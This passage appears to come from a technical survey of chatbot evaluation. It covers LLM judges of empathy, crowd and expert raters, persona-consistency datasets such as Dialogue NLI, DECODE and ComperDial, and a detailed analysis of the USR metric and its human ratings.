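| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Three graduate researchers | 70, from five chatbots pooled | 0.65 (Spearman) |
| She and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three crowd workers per dialogue | 100 from each of four models, analysed separately | 0.72, 0.61, 0.46 and undefined (Pearson) |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5 | Two clinical psychology experts | 120, from six models pooled | 0.01 and 0.03 (Pearson) |
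| Suh and colleagues | A prompted language model | The users themselves | 672 | 0.37 (Spearman) |

Deng and colleagues also report a figure of 0.72 for empathy, but this measures how reliable the three raters' average scores were and is not the judge's result.

### Why the results differ so much

A correlation depends on how much the responses differ, as well as on how good the judge is. Suppose a judge and a rater both perceive the same underlying empathy in each response, but each makes independent errors of the same size. If the underlying empathy has a standard deviation of s across responses and the errors have one of n, the expected correlation is

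r = s² / (s² + n²)

If the judge's errors are half a point and the responses vary by a full point, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the judge's errors stay the same but the responses vary by only a quarter of a point, it gives 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.2.

This effect probably helped Deng and colleagues' judge. Its average empathy scores for their five chatbots ranged from about 4.2 out of 10 for a small model to about 7.4 for GPT-4o. A judge can achieve a fair correlation on such a mixture just by recognising the weak chatbot. She and colleagues removed this advantage by calculating a separate correlation for each model, so their 0.72 for DeepSeek's dialogues is more impressive than the 0.65.

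The undefined result in the table is an extreme case. Gemini gave all 100 dialogues by OpenAI's o3-pro a 5 for general empathy, and a correlation can't be calculated when one set of scores is identical. Crowd workers rated o3-pro and DeepSeek almost equally, with averages of 4.03 and 4.04, while Gemini put o3-pro well ahead, at 5 against 4.25. But Gemini scored the two weaker models about 0.8 points lower than people did. She and colleagues examined the largest disagreements and found that o3-pro tended to point out the patient's mistake and suggest a remedy. Gemini's explanations for its scores cited politeness, accuracy and suitable advice, while the human raters wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress first.

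High scores may also explain part of Meng and colleagues' near-zero correlations. The experts' average empathy scores for two of the six models were 4.95 and 4.97, which leaves almost no variation within a third of the sample. But they gave lower scores to other models, including GPT-5-Nano, whose dialogues both judges rated at 4.9 or higher. The experts favoured models that asked many open questions, and the judges apparently did not. The low correlations therefore seem to reflect a disagreement about what empathy is, not only a lack of variation.

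Changing only the raters can change the result. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini's kappa for whether a response would make someone feel understood was 0.53 against the experts and 0.06 against the crowd. Anyone with only the crowd ratings would have concluded that Gemini was useless as a judge.

Shared instructions should help too, but they don't guarantee agreement. Deng and colleagues gave their raters the same prompts and scoring guide as the judge, and Meng and colleagues also used identical guides, but the two studies got opposite results. When the guide is shared, high agreement shows that the judge applies it as people do. That is useful, but the guide may not capture what a user would find empathetic, and none of the three studies of generated dialogues had a real user to ask.

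Asking people to compare two responses directly avoids differences in how they use a rating scale. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that people's scores for the same text differed widely, but they tended to agree on which of two responses to a question was more empathetic. GPT-4o matched the human ordering in 78% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, and a small model trained on about 45,000 rated texts in 78%. These pairs were easier than most, because one response in each had been written to be empathetic and the other to be neutral or unempathetic. The judges were less reliable when the difference was subtle.

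*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) similarly reports that people agreed with the model's preference more often when the gap between the model's scores for the two conversations was larger. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) lets the judge rate both responses as equally empathetic when the call is close, which made the judge's verdicts more consistent with human ratings.

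Test sets can also exaggerate agreement by leaving out close cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which studies traits such as guardedness rather than empathy, warns that its own figures may be exaggerated for this reason. The researchers chose 300 responses for human rating from the low, middle and high ranges of the judges' scores, which widened the spread.

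Agreement with people on empathy doesn't guarantee agreement on related qualities either. In *SPLIT* (2026), a study of responses in English and Ukrainian, a panel of language models showed weak but statistically significant agreement with people on empathy, and none on whether responses suited the cultural context. Most of the judges in these studies are several model generations old, so a current judge needs to be tested separately.

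### Whether to trust crowd workers

Crowd workers supply most empathy ratings because they are cheap and available, but they may be too generous. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, they gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. If they raise every score by the same amount, the correlation between their ratings and an evaluator's scores doesn't change, so the evaluator can still be tested that way.

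More importantly, crowd workers and experts disagree about where a supporter shows empathy. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a supporter dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way. For example, one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One of the four crowd workers agreed, but the others marked it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding.

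Training is one possible remedy. Sharma and colleagues gave eight crowd workers up to an hour of phone calls each, plus feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The workers then labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and responses, and their agreement with each other averaged a kappa of 0.69. Kumar and colleagues argue that this training wasn't enough, because the workers' agreement with experts on explorations was 0.51, while pairs of experts reached at least 0.74. But on emotional reactions the same workers reached 0.70, higher than any pair of experts. Untrained workers mostly stayed below 0.4 on the other sets of questions, which suggests that training helps, though the comparison is rough because the questions and conversations were different. Averaging the scores of several untrained workers did not close the gap.

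A stronger defence of crowd workers is that the experts may be the wrong standard. For some conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd's scores were closer to those ratings than the experts' scores were on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers and the people who had asked for support were both just being nice. That is possible, because kappa can be higher when two groups use the same part of the scale, even if they rank the responses differently. A rank correlation would help settle the question.

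Even 0.33 is too low for crowd ratings to replace users' own. Experts are a sensible choice for checking whether a chatbot follows good counselling practice, but a claim that users feel understood needs ratings from users, which aren't always obtainable. Sharma and colleagues decided against asking people seeking mental health support because this is difficult and ethically risky. They relied instead on the empathy expressed in the text, citing psychotherapy research that links it to better outcomes for clients.

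## Asking whether a chatbot keeps to its persona

A chatbot with the persona "I have two dogs" can keep to it by mentioning the dogs, by not contradicting the persona, or by not contradicting its own earlier messages. The table shows how three possible responses do on each criterion.

| Response | Mentions the persona | Agrees with the persona | Agrees with its own earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
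| "My dogs are asleep" | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has denied having dogs |
| "I love the beach" | No | Yes, by not contradicting it | Yes, unless it has said it hates the beach |
| "I have never had a pet" | No | No | Yes, unless it has mentioned having a pet |

Keeping to a persona can mean using it, not contradicting it, or not contradicting oneself. If a chatbot's persona includes having dogs, talking only about the beach wouldn't contradict the persona, but it wouldn't use it either. If the chatbot said "I have never had a pet", it would contradict the persona, but a user who couldn't see the persona wouldn't notice. If it later said "My dogs are asleep", it would match the persona again but contradict its earlier statement. For the USR data, raters judged whether a response uses the persona, not whether it contradicts it.

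### The PersonaChat evaluation

Zhang and colleagues tested chatbots on PersonaChat in 2018 by repeating the procedure that had produced the corpus, with a chatbot secretly taking one worker's place. The other worker then scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 for fluency, engagingness and consistency. The consistency question included an example of inconsistency, saying "I have a dog" and then "I have no pets". Finally, in a task called persona detection, the worker saw the chatbot's persona alongside a random one and guessed which was the chatbot's. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

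| Speaker | Has a persona | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 0.95 |
| Chatbot that writes responses | No | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 0.51 |
| Chatbot that writes responses | Yes | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot that picks responses | No | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 0.59 |
| Chatbot that picks responses | Yes | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
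| Chatbot trained on Twitter | No | 3.21 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 0.57 |

Workers saw the speaker's persona only after they had scored consistency, so that score could only measure whether the speaker seemed to contradict itself. A chatbot whose persona had dogs would have lost no points for consistently denying that it had ever had a pet. Persona detection is closer to measuring whether the speaker mentions details of its persona. One remark about dogs can reveal the persona, even if the chatbot later denies having any.

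Zhang and colleagues concluded that workers found chatbots with personas more consistent, but their results barely support this. Giving a chatbot a persona raised its consistency score by 0.16 in one case and 0.08 in the other. With 100 dialogues per chatbot and scores this spread out, chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.19. The gains in persona detection, 0.21 and 0.22, are about three times the typical chance difference for that measure. So the personas were recognisable, but it's unclear whether they made the chatbots contradict themselves less.

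### Labelling contradictions

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treats consistency as a form of natural language inference, an established task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Comparing a message with a persona sentence tests persona consistency, and comparing two messages by the same speaker tests self-consistency. Welleck and colleagues define contradiction more broadly than logicians do, and include pairs such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" because one person is unlikely to say both.

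To build their dataset, Dialogue NLI, they had crowd workers reduce each of PersonaChat's 10,832 persona sentences to a three-part fact, such as (I, have_pet, dog). A program attached these facts to messages with matching words, and simple rules then produced the labels:

- Two sentences with the same fact are an entailment.
- Two sentences are neutral if their facts are independent, such as owning a car and owning pets, or if one of them is a message with no fact attached, such as a greeting.
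- Two sentences are a contradiction if one reverses the other (liking and disliking cooking), gives an incompatible description (short and tall) or changes a number (three sisters and four sisters).

Under this scheme, entailment only means that two sentences convey the same basic fact, so "My dogs are asleep" is an entailment of "I have two dogs", although owning dogs doesn't imply that they are asleep. Paired with the same sentence, "I love the beach" is neutral and "I have never had a pet" is a contradiction. The rules wouldn't have generated this contradiction, because they reverse a fact only when both sentences name the same thing, and "dog" and "pet" are different entries. To recognize the contradiction, a program trained on the data has to infer that a dog is a pet.

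The rules produced 310,110 pairs for training and 16,500 for testing. Welleck and colleagues then had three crowd workers check each test pair and kept the 12,376 on which at least two agreed with the automatic label, discarding a quarter of the pairs. The best program they trained labeled 92% of the kept pairs correctly.

They used this program to make a chatbot less likely to pick responses that contradicted its persona, and had people hold 100 conversations with each version. This time, the raters saw the persona and could mark each message as consistent with it, as contradicting it or an earlier message, or as neither. In figures adjusted for strict and lenient raters, the change reduced contradictions from 25% of messages to 16% and raised consistent messages from 27% to 35%. In the unadjusted figures, at least half of each version's messages received neither mark.

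Because so many messages are neutral, how they are scored can decide the result. In *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (2023), raters gave a response 1 if it didn't match the persona, 2 if it was irrelevant and 3 if it was consistent. A chatbot that only talked about the beach would average 2, and so would one that mentioned its dogs half the time and denied having any the other half. *Q²* (2021), which presents an automatic evaluator, counts neutral messages such as "I love the beach" as inconsistent, on the grounds that a message should have some basis in the persona or the conversation.

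Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) dropped the neutral label in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. The labels in their dataset, DECODE, show only whether the last message of a dialogue contradicts something the speaker said earlier. The persona does not affect the label, so "I have never had a pet" is a contradiction only if the speaker has already mentioned having one.

Crowd workers wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues by adding one or two messages to existing dialogues, including some from EmpatheticDialogues and ConvAI2. For validation and testing, Nie and colleagues used only the 4,121 whose contradictions three other workers had confirmed. They added an equal number of dialogues without contradictions. A separate test set has 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself. In one, the chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom and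 then that it doesn't have any kids yet.

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of detecting contradictions. One detector read the whole conversation at once, while the other compared the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and reported the highest probability of a contradiction. The whole-conversation detector did better on dialogues written by crowd workers (97% correct against 93%) but much worse on conversations with chatbots (70% against 85%). When the researchers deleted the messages that the last one contradicted, the whole-conversation detector was right only 34% of the time, against 78% for the other. It had apparently learned what deliberately contradictory messages tend to look like, without comparing them with the earlier messages.

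Even the better detector gave many false alarms on the unfiltered chatbot conversations, where only 381 of the 8,933 messages were contradictions. It found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were real ones, or about 280 correct flags and 900 false alarms. Its average score for each chatbot still had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found, presumably because the false alarms were spread fairly evenly across chatbots.

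The detector became a poor measure of contradiction once it was used to choose the responses. When Nie and colleagues used it to filter BlenderBot's candidate responses, the share it flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%.

### ComperDial

Dialogue NLI and DECODE contain labels rather than quality ratings. *ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings for 97 chatbots entered in the Commonsense Persona-grounded Dialogue Challenge. Entrants either ran their own models on limited hardware or wrote prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

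The contexts came from new conversations between people role-playing detailed personas. One persona, for example, was a 46-year-old rancher who had once won a relay race and wanted to pass the ranch on to his children. To limit the cost of rating, Wakaki and colleagues used only 15 of these conversations, each with seven points at which a chatbot had to respond. Two people also wrote responses, which makes 99 "systems". The benchmark therefore has 15 × 7 × 99 = 10,395 rated responses and 15 × 99 = 1,485 rated dialogues.

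Six trained research assistants gave each response, and separately each dialogue, an overall score from 1 to 5. They considered fluency, coherence, consistency with the conversation, engagingness, persona consistency and humanness. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for responses and 0.62 for dialogues. Wakaki and colleagues call this high, though their threshold was only 0.4.

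ComperDial measures persona consistency only indirectly. Raters gave a single score based on six qualities, one of which was whether the responses "demonstrate the persona" in a way that fits the profile. This criterion combines mentioning the profile with not contradicting it. For dialogues with low scores, raters also marked which of the six qualities lowered the score.

The chatbots also responded to the original human dialogue, in which a person had written their character's earlier messages. All 99 systems therefore had the same contexts, which makes comparisons fair. But this method can't show whether a chatbot would stay consistent with its own earlier statements, because they are left out of later contexts. In a scene at a fruit market, for example, one chatbot began by talking about fishing spots, but in the next context its character introduced herself as a runway model.

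Rating the seven responses together reversed the order of two chatbots in the fruit market dialogue. One averaged 3.76 for its individual responses and the other 2.86, but as whole dialogues they scored 3.00 and 3.67. The chatbot whose score dropped often gave long, crowded answers, a fault that the separate ratings missed. A test that only counted mentions of the persona would reward such answers. When asked whether she worked for famous brands, for example, its character mentioned her runway work, a magazine cover, her beauty, the people she inspires and her hope of becoming a brand ambassador.

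Wakaki and colleagues tested automatic evaluators on the benchmark, including their own, CPDScore. It prompts a language model with criteria based on the raters' guidelines. The table gives Spearman correlations. BLEURT is trained to compare a response's meaning with that of a reference, and UniEval is trained to score several qualities.

| Evaluator | Responses | Dialogues | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
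| F-1 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| BLEURT | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| UniEval | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| CPDScore with GPT-4, no reference | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The system-level figures are more reliable than most because they cover 99 systems. BLEURT did poorly on individual responses but ranked the systems well once scores were averaged over each system's 105 responses. F-1 may look worse here than it would elsewhere because the competition's leaderboard used it. Some entrants probably tuned their chatbots to raise it, which would weaken its connection with quality.

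The judge's success depended heavily on its prompt. GPT-4's correlation for individual responses was 0.24 with an existing prompt designed to measure engagingness and 0.68 with the best CPDScore prompt (0.71 after averaging three runs). But even the best result is for overall quality, so a judge could do well on ComperDial by penalising unnatural responses without ever checking the persona.

### Whether LLM judges can assess a persona

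Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, re-examined LAPDOG, a chatbot that supplements its short persona with stories retrieved from a separate collection. LAPDOG's developers had reported small gains over a version without stories, using F1 and similar word-overlap scores. Zhang and Traum found that LAPDOG's code had dropped some messages from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. The stories could also conflict with the persona. For a third-grade character, LAPDOG retrieved a story about being hired by Disney as a customer service representative.

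They retrained both versions on complete conversations and compared their responses in 20 dialogues with the original human ones. Two people and two language models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the responses from 1 to 5. The people's ratings averaged 3.85 for the human responses, 2.83 for the version without stories and 2.45 for LAPDOG. The language models' ratings averaged 4.08, 2.60 and 2.40. The difference between the two chatbots was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the stories helped.

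Zhang and Traum describe the human and model ratings as closely aligned. The average Pearson correlation was 0.44 between the two people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 across pairs of a person and a model. The models therefore agreed with people only moderately, but about as well as people agreed with each other. The word-overlap scores did much worse, with correlations between -0.01 and 0.19. These scores can be high even when a response contradicts the reference. In one of Zhang and Traum's examples, the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", and changing "Yes" to "No" still earns a BLEU score of 89 out of 100.

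With 20 dialogues and ratings of overall quality only, the study can't establish that models are good judges of persona consistency in particular. Other recent studies come closer:

- In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which checks each line against the persona and against the speaker's other lines, a model agreed with people 77% of the time on average, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. Checking against the persona matched human judgments most reliably.
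- In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play responses to 200 queries had Pearson correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 with two human raters, who correlated with each other at 0.88.
- In *Persona-Pruner* (2026), 50 people ranked the outputs of five models on qualities including faithfulness to the character. Their average rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with those of two language models, though averaging helps to raise such figures.

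Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge can't assess how well someone plays a character unless it can recognise who is speaking. In their test, a model sees two lines of dialogue and the name of the first speaker, and must choose the second speaker from four or five candidates with detailed profiles. Most of the 28,565 items come from English novels, and the rest from Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to people of different ages. The correct answer comes from the source, so the test needs no ratings.

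The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the speaker correctly in 68.8% of items, compared with 90.8% for people. In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A later version of Gemini chose Hermione over Ron as the speaker because the reply sounded measured.

These percentages come from different sets of items. Zhou and colleagues removed every item on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer more than 50% confidence, which probably lowered other models' scores too. The 20 human volunteers each answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong. Their results show that people can answer most of the questions a strong model gets wrong, but they don't measure the gap between people and models on ordinary dialogue. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

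The test also probably doesn't measure a skill that every judge needs. A judge of persona consistency normally knows who is speaking and is given the persona, so it can notice that "I have never had a pet" conflicts with "I have two dogs" without guessing the speaker's identity. Recognising a character from two lines matters more for judging whether a chatbot sounds like Hermione, where the evidence includes tone and motive as well as facts.

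### Persona drift in long conversations

Most of these tests use short conversations, but chatbots can lose their persona gradually, which researchers call persona drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models kept to their personas less and less, especially when they also had a task to complete, and their responses became more like those of a model without a persona.

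*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the chatbot the same questions about its persona before every turn, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions don't influence what follows. The dog owner might be asked, "Do you have any pets?" The chatbot counts as not having drifted if its answers stay close in meaning to those it gave before the conversation began. But a chatbot that denied having pets from the start would also pass. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its measure, which compares later behaviour with the model's early behaviour rather than with the intended persona.

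Human ratings of drift are harder to find. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* used four language models to score conversations of 28 turns. The models' scores agreed closely, but the paper warns that this doesn't show that people would agree with them, and calls for human ratings to check. *Persona-Pruner* had 50 human participants but scored consistency over ten-turn conversations automatically.

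One likely reason is the number of comparisons required. If a chatbot with a five-sentence persona sends 100 messages, checking every message against every persona sentence takes 500 comparisons. Checking every message against every other message takes another 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. A rater who reads the conversation once won't make all of these comparisons, and will probably not notice if the chatbot denies in message 90 something it mentioned in message 4.

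## USR: six ratings per response from dialogue researchers

The USR data cover several qualities discussed so far, including whether a response is interesting and whether it uses the speaker's persona. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected 660 responses to 120 conversations and had dialogue researchers score each response on six scales. In the same paper, they introduced an automatic evaluator, also called USR, and tested it on these ratings.

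### The responses

Half of the conversations come from Topical-Chat and half from the ConvAI2 version of PersonaChat. Mehri and Eskenazi gathered six responses for each of the 60 Topical-Chat contexts, or 360 in total. In each set of six, one was the original next message from the corpus, one was a new response written by a person, and four came from a chatbot.

All four chatbot responses came from one small Transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) trained on Topical-Chat. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the responses differed only in the method for choosing each word. One used argmax decoding, which always picks the most probable word. The other three used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least p. The values of p were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

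Suppose the three most probable next words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15. With p at 0.3, the first word alone reaches the threshold, so the model always picks it, as with argmax. With p at 0.5, the model samples from the first two words, and with p at 0.7, from all three.

For PersonaChat there were five responses to each of 60 contexts, or 300 in total. The five were the original message, a new human response, and one response from each of three models built for the ConvAI2 competition. Two of the models were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. One was a plain language model, and the other was a sequence-to-sequence model, which encodes the context before it writes a response. The third model was a memory network, which looks up relevant entries in a stored memory. Mehri and Eskenazi dropped a fourth model because it might already have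 seen some of the test material (data leakage).

Each Topical-Chat response was supposed to build on an interesting fact, which the raters also saw. In PersonaChat, a persona replaced the fact. The aim was to collect responses of varying quality rather than to find the best chatbot.

### The raters and their instructions

Six dialogue researchers did the rating. Three of them rated each of the 660 responses, and each rater gave a response six scores, for a total of 11,880. Mehri and Eskenazi say they didn't use crowd workers because the instructions were long, the raters had to take part in a trial round and a group discussion, and having many ratings from a few people makes it possible to study how individuals differ.

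In the trial round, each researcher rated 30 responses to five contexts. The group then met and revised the instructions, partly by expanding the scale for maintaining context from two points to three.

| Scale | Range | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0–1 | It is hard to tell what the speaker means | The meaning is clear |
| Natural | 1–3 | A person would not naturally say it | A person might well say it |
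| Maintains Context | 1–3 | Ignores the conversation or changes the topic drastically | On topic and clearly acknowledges what came before |
| Interesting | 1–3 | Generic and dull | Very interesting, or presents an interesting fact |
| Uses Knowledge | 0–1 | Doesn't mention the fact at all | Uses the fact well |
| Overall Quality | 1–5 | Completely invalid | Good, with no strong flaws |

The instructions illustrate most of these scores with examples. In one, two people discuss basketball players who go broke after they retire. One response agrees, then asks whether the other person knew that *Space Jam* is the highest-grossing basketball movie. It gets a 2 for Maintains Context because it acknowledges the conversation only in a generic way. A longer response, which gets a 3, points out that players can earn money in movies, gives the same fact, and suggests that one of the broke players could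 be in the sequel. Both get a 3 for Interesting.

Raters scored Interesting by a fixed rule instead of their own taste, because some people find football interesting and others don't. An opinion or thought that could engage the other person gets a 2, while an interesting fact gets a 3. The rule makes the scores more consistent, but it suits Topical-Chat, where people share facts, better than PersonaChat, where they get to know each other. A warm or funny reply might hold someone's attention better than a piece of trivia and still get only a 2.

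A response that mentions the fact but gets it wrong fits neither description on the Uses Knowledge scale, and the instructions include no rule for scoring it. The same problem arises when a speaker whose persona has two dogs says, "I have never had a pet."

Mehri and Eskenazi thank four people for help with the annotation, so they may have been the other two raters. The raters had all discussed the instructions together, and people who have only the written instructions might apply them differently.

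### The scores

The table gives the average scores for each source of responses.

| Source | Understandable | Natural | Maintains Context | Interesting | Uses Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat: original message | 0.95 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.64 | 0.72 | 4.25 |
| Topical-Chat: new human response | 0.99 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.90 | 0.96 | 4.80 |
| Topical-Chat: argmax | 0.60 | 2.08 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 2.76 |
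| Topical-Chat: nucleus, 0.3 | 0.51 | 2.02 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 0.42 | 2.40 |
| Topical-Chat: nucleus, 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 2.29 |
| Topical-Chat: nucleus, 0.7 | 0.52 | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 0.37 | 2.39 |
| PersonaChat: original message | 0.99 | 2.89 | 2.82 | 2.67 | 0.56 | 4.36 |
| PersonaChat: new human response | 1.00 | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 0.96 | 4.80 |
| PersonaChat: language model | 0.97 | 2.63 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0.08 | 2.98 |
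| PersonaChat: sequence-to-sequence | 0.92 | 2.64 | 2.49 | 2.29 | 0.47 | 3.47 |
| PersonaChat: memory network | 0.93 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.56 | 0.17 | 3.25 |

The Topical-Chat chatbot was poor even for its time. Its average overall ratings ranged from 2.29 to 2.76, below the 3 that means neither good nor bad, and about half of its responses were hard to understand. An evaluator can therefore get a fair correlation on Topical-Chat by detecting responses that make no sense. This doesn't work on PersonaChat, where over 90% of the chatbots' responses were understandable.

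New human responses scored 4.80 on both corpora, well above the original messages. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that people wrote the new responses with the rating in mind, while the original speakers cared more about the conversation as a whole. The Uses Knowledge scores fit this explanation, since the original PersonaChat speakers referred to their persona in only 56% of the rated messages, compared with 96% of the new responses. Mentioning a persona that often would be tiresome in a whole conversation, but people rating single responses wouldn't notice.

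The raters also differed in what they valued. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression for each of the five people who had rated Topical-Chat responses, predicting that person's overall score from their other five ratings. One rater gave most weight to naturalness, while another cared more about whether the response used the fact.

A regression of this kind predicted the overall scores almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. The overall question began "Given your answers above", so raters had been told to base their overall score on the other five ratings, and the correlation shows that they did. Mehri and Eskenazi take it as a sign that the five qualities cover everything that matters, but it can't show whether raters would have cared about empathy or humour if the form had asked about them.

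### How the USR evaluator works

The evaluator combines three scores for each response. All three come from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learned to fill in missing words. Mehri and Eskenazi trained it further on the dialogues.

The first score measures how predictable the wording is. The program hides one word of the response at a time, and RoBERTa estimates the probability of the hidden word from the context and the rest of the response. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

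M = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

M is meant to capture whether a response is understandable and natural. For a three-word response with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, M is about -4.6. If the last word's probability is 0.001 instead, M falls to about -9.2. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign in front, which would give the highest scores to the least likely responses, but the reported correlations with naturalness are positive, so the program presumably doesn't apply the minus sign.

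The other two are retrieval scores. Mehri and Eskenazi trained RoBERTa to distinguish the true next message in a conversation from one picked at random, and the score is the model's estimated probability that a response is the true one. One version (C) takes the conversation and the fact as input and is meant to capture whether a response maintains the context and is interesting. The other (F) takes only the fact and is meant to capture whether the response uses it.

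It may seem odd to measure interest this way. The reasoning is that a generic message such as "I agree" turns up equally often as a true response and as a random one, so the model can only guess. Suppose a response is k times as likely after this context as after a random one. If the training data contain equal numbers of true and random messages, an ideal model gives it a score of

k / (k + 1)

A generic response such as "I agree" has a k of 1 and scores 0.5, while a response that is nine times as likely in this context scores 0.9. An unrelated piece of trivia has a k below 1, so it scores less than "I agree", although raters following their instructions would give it a 3 for Interesting. C measures how specifically a response fits its context, which often but not always goes together with being interesting.

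*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, a 2022 paper that rebuilt this part of USR, adds that the original program uses only the previous message. The rebuilt version matched human ratings better when it used more of the conversation.

In the last step, USR combines the scores into one number. Mehri and Eskenazi chose the score that best matched the human ratings of each quality, and weighted the five choices with the regression that they had fitted to the raters' scores. Leaving out constants and rescaling, and assuming that the regression is a weighted sum, this gives

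Topical-Chat: w₁M + w₂M + w₃C + w₄C + w₅F

PersonaChat: w₁M + w₂C + w₃C + w₄C + w₅C

with one weight each for Understandable, Natural, Maintains Context, Interesting and Uses Knowledge, in that order. On PersonaChat, the same number therefore stands in for four different qualities. It can't reveal, for example, that a response is natural but dull.

### How well it matches the raters

The table shows turn-level Spearman correlations between each score and the human ratings. For comparison, it includes METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word. Mehri and Eskenazi left out the original messages because METEOR uses them as references, so the figures cover 300 Topical-Chat and 240 PersonaChat responses.

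| Human rating | METEOR | M (wording) | C (conversation and fact) | F (fact only) | Combined USR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat: Understandable | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Topical-Chat: Natural | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Topical-Chat: Maintains Context | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Topical-Chat: Interesting | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Topical-Chat: Uses Knowledge | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
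| Topical-Chat: Overall | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| PersonaChat: Understandable | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 | -0.04 | 0.13 |
| PersonaChat: Natural | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| PersonaChat: Maintains Context | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.56 | -0.02 | 0.53 |
| PersonaChat: Interesting | 0.01 | -0.10 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| PersonaChat: Uses Knowledge | 0.17 | -0.08 | 0.63 | -0.09 | 0.32 |
| PersonaChat: Overall | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.61 | -0.05 | 0.41 |

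On Topical-Chat, USR only slightly outperforms METEOR for overall quality, at 0.42 against 0.39, and each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.05. The gap in Pearson correlation is larger, at 0.42 against 0.34. USR's more important advantage is that it doesn't need a reference response.

On PersonaChat the lead over METEOR is clear, but almost all of it comes from C. C alone has a correlation of 0.61 with overall quality, which falls to 0.41 when C is combined with M. M has almost no correlation with overall quality there, probably because nearly all the responses were fluent enough.

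F does badly on PersonaChat even at detecting whether a response uses the persona, which is what it is meant to measure, with a correlation of -0.09. Mehri and Eskenazi note that PersonaChat responses depend on both the conversation and the persona. This explains why C does well, but not why F, which is based on the persona, can't detect its use.

The combined evaluator's scores also have almost no correlation (0.02) with the Interesting ratings on PersonaChat. Counting words works much better. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports that response length had a Spearman correlation with the Interesting ratings of 0.42 on PersonaChat and 0.41 on Topical-Chat. These figures include the original human messages, which USR's do not, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap on PersonaChat. The link with length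 makes sense given the instructions, since presenting an interesting fact takes more words than saying "I agree".

### The 0.48 in the abstract

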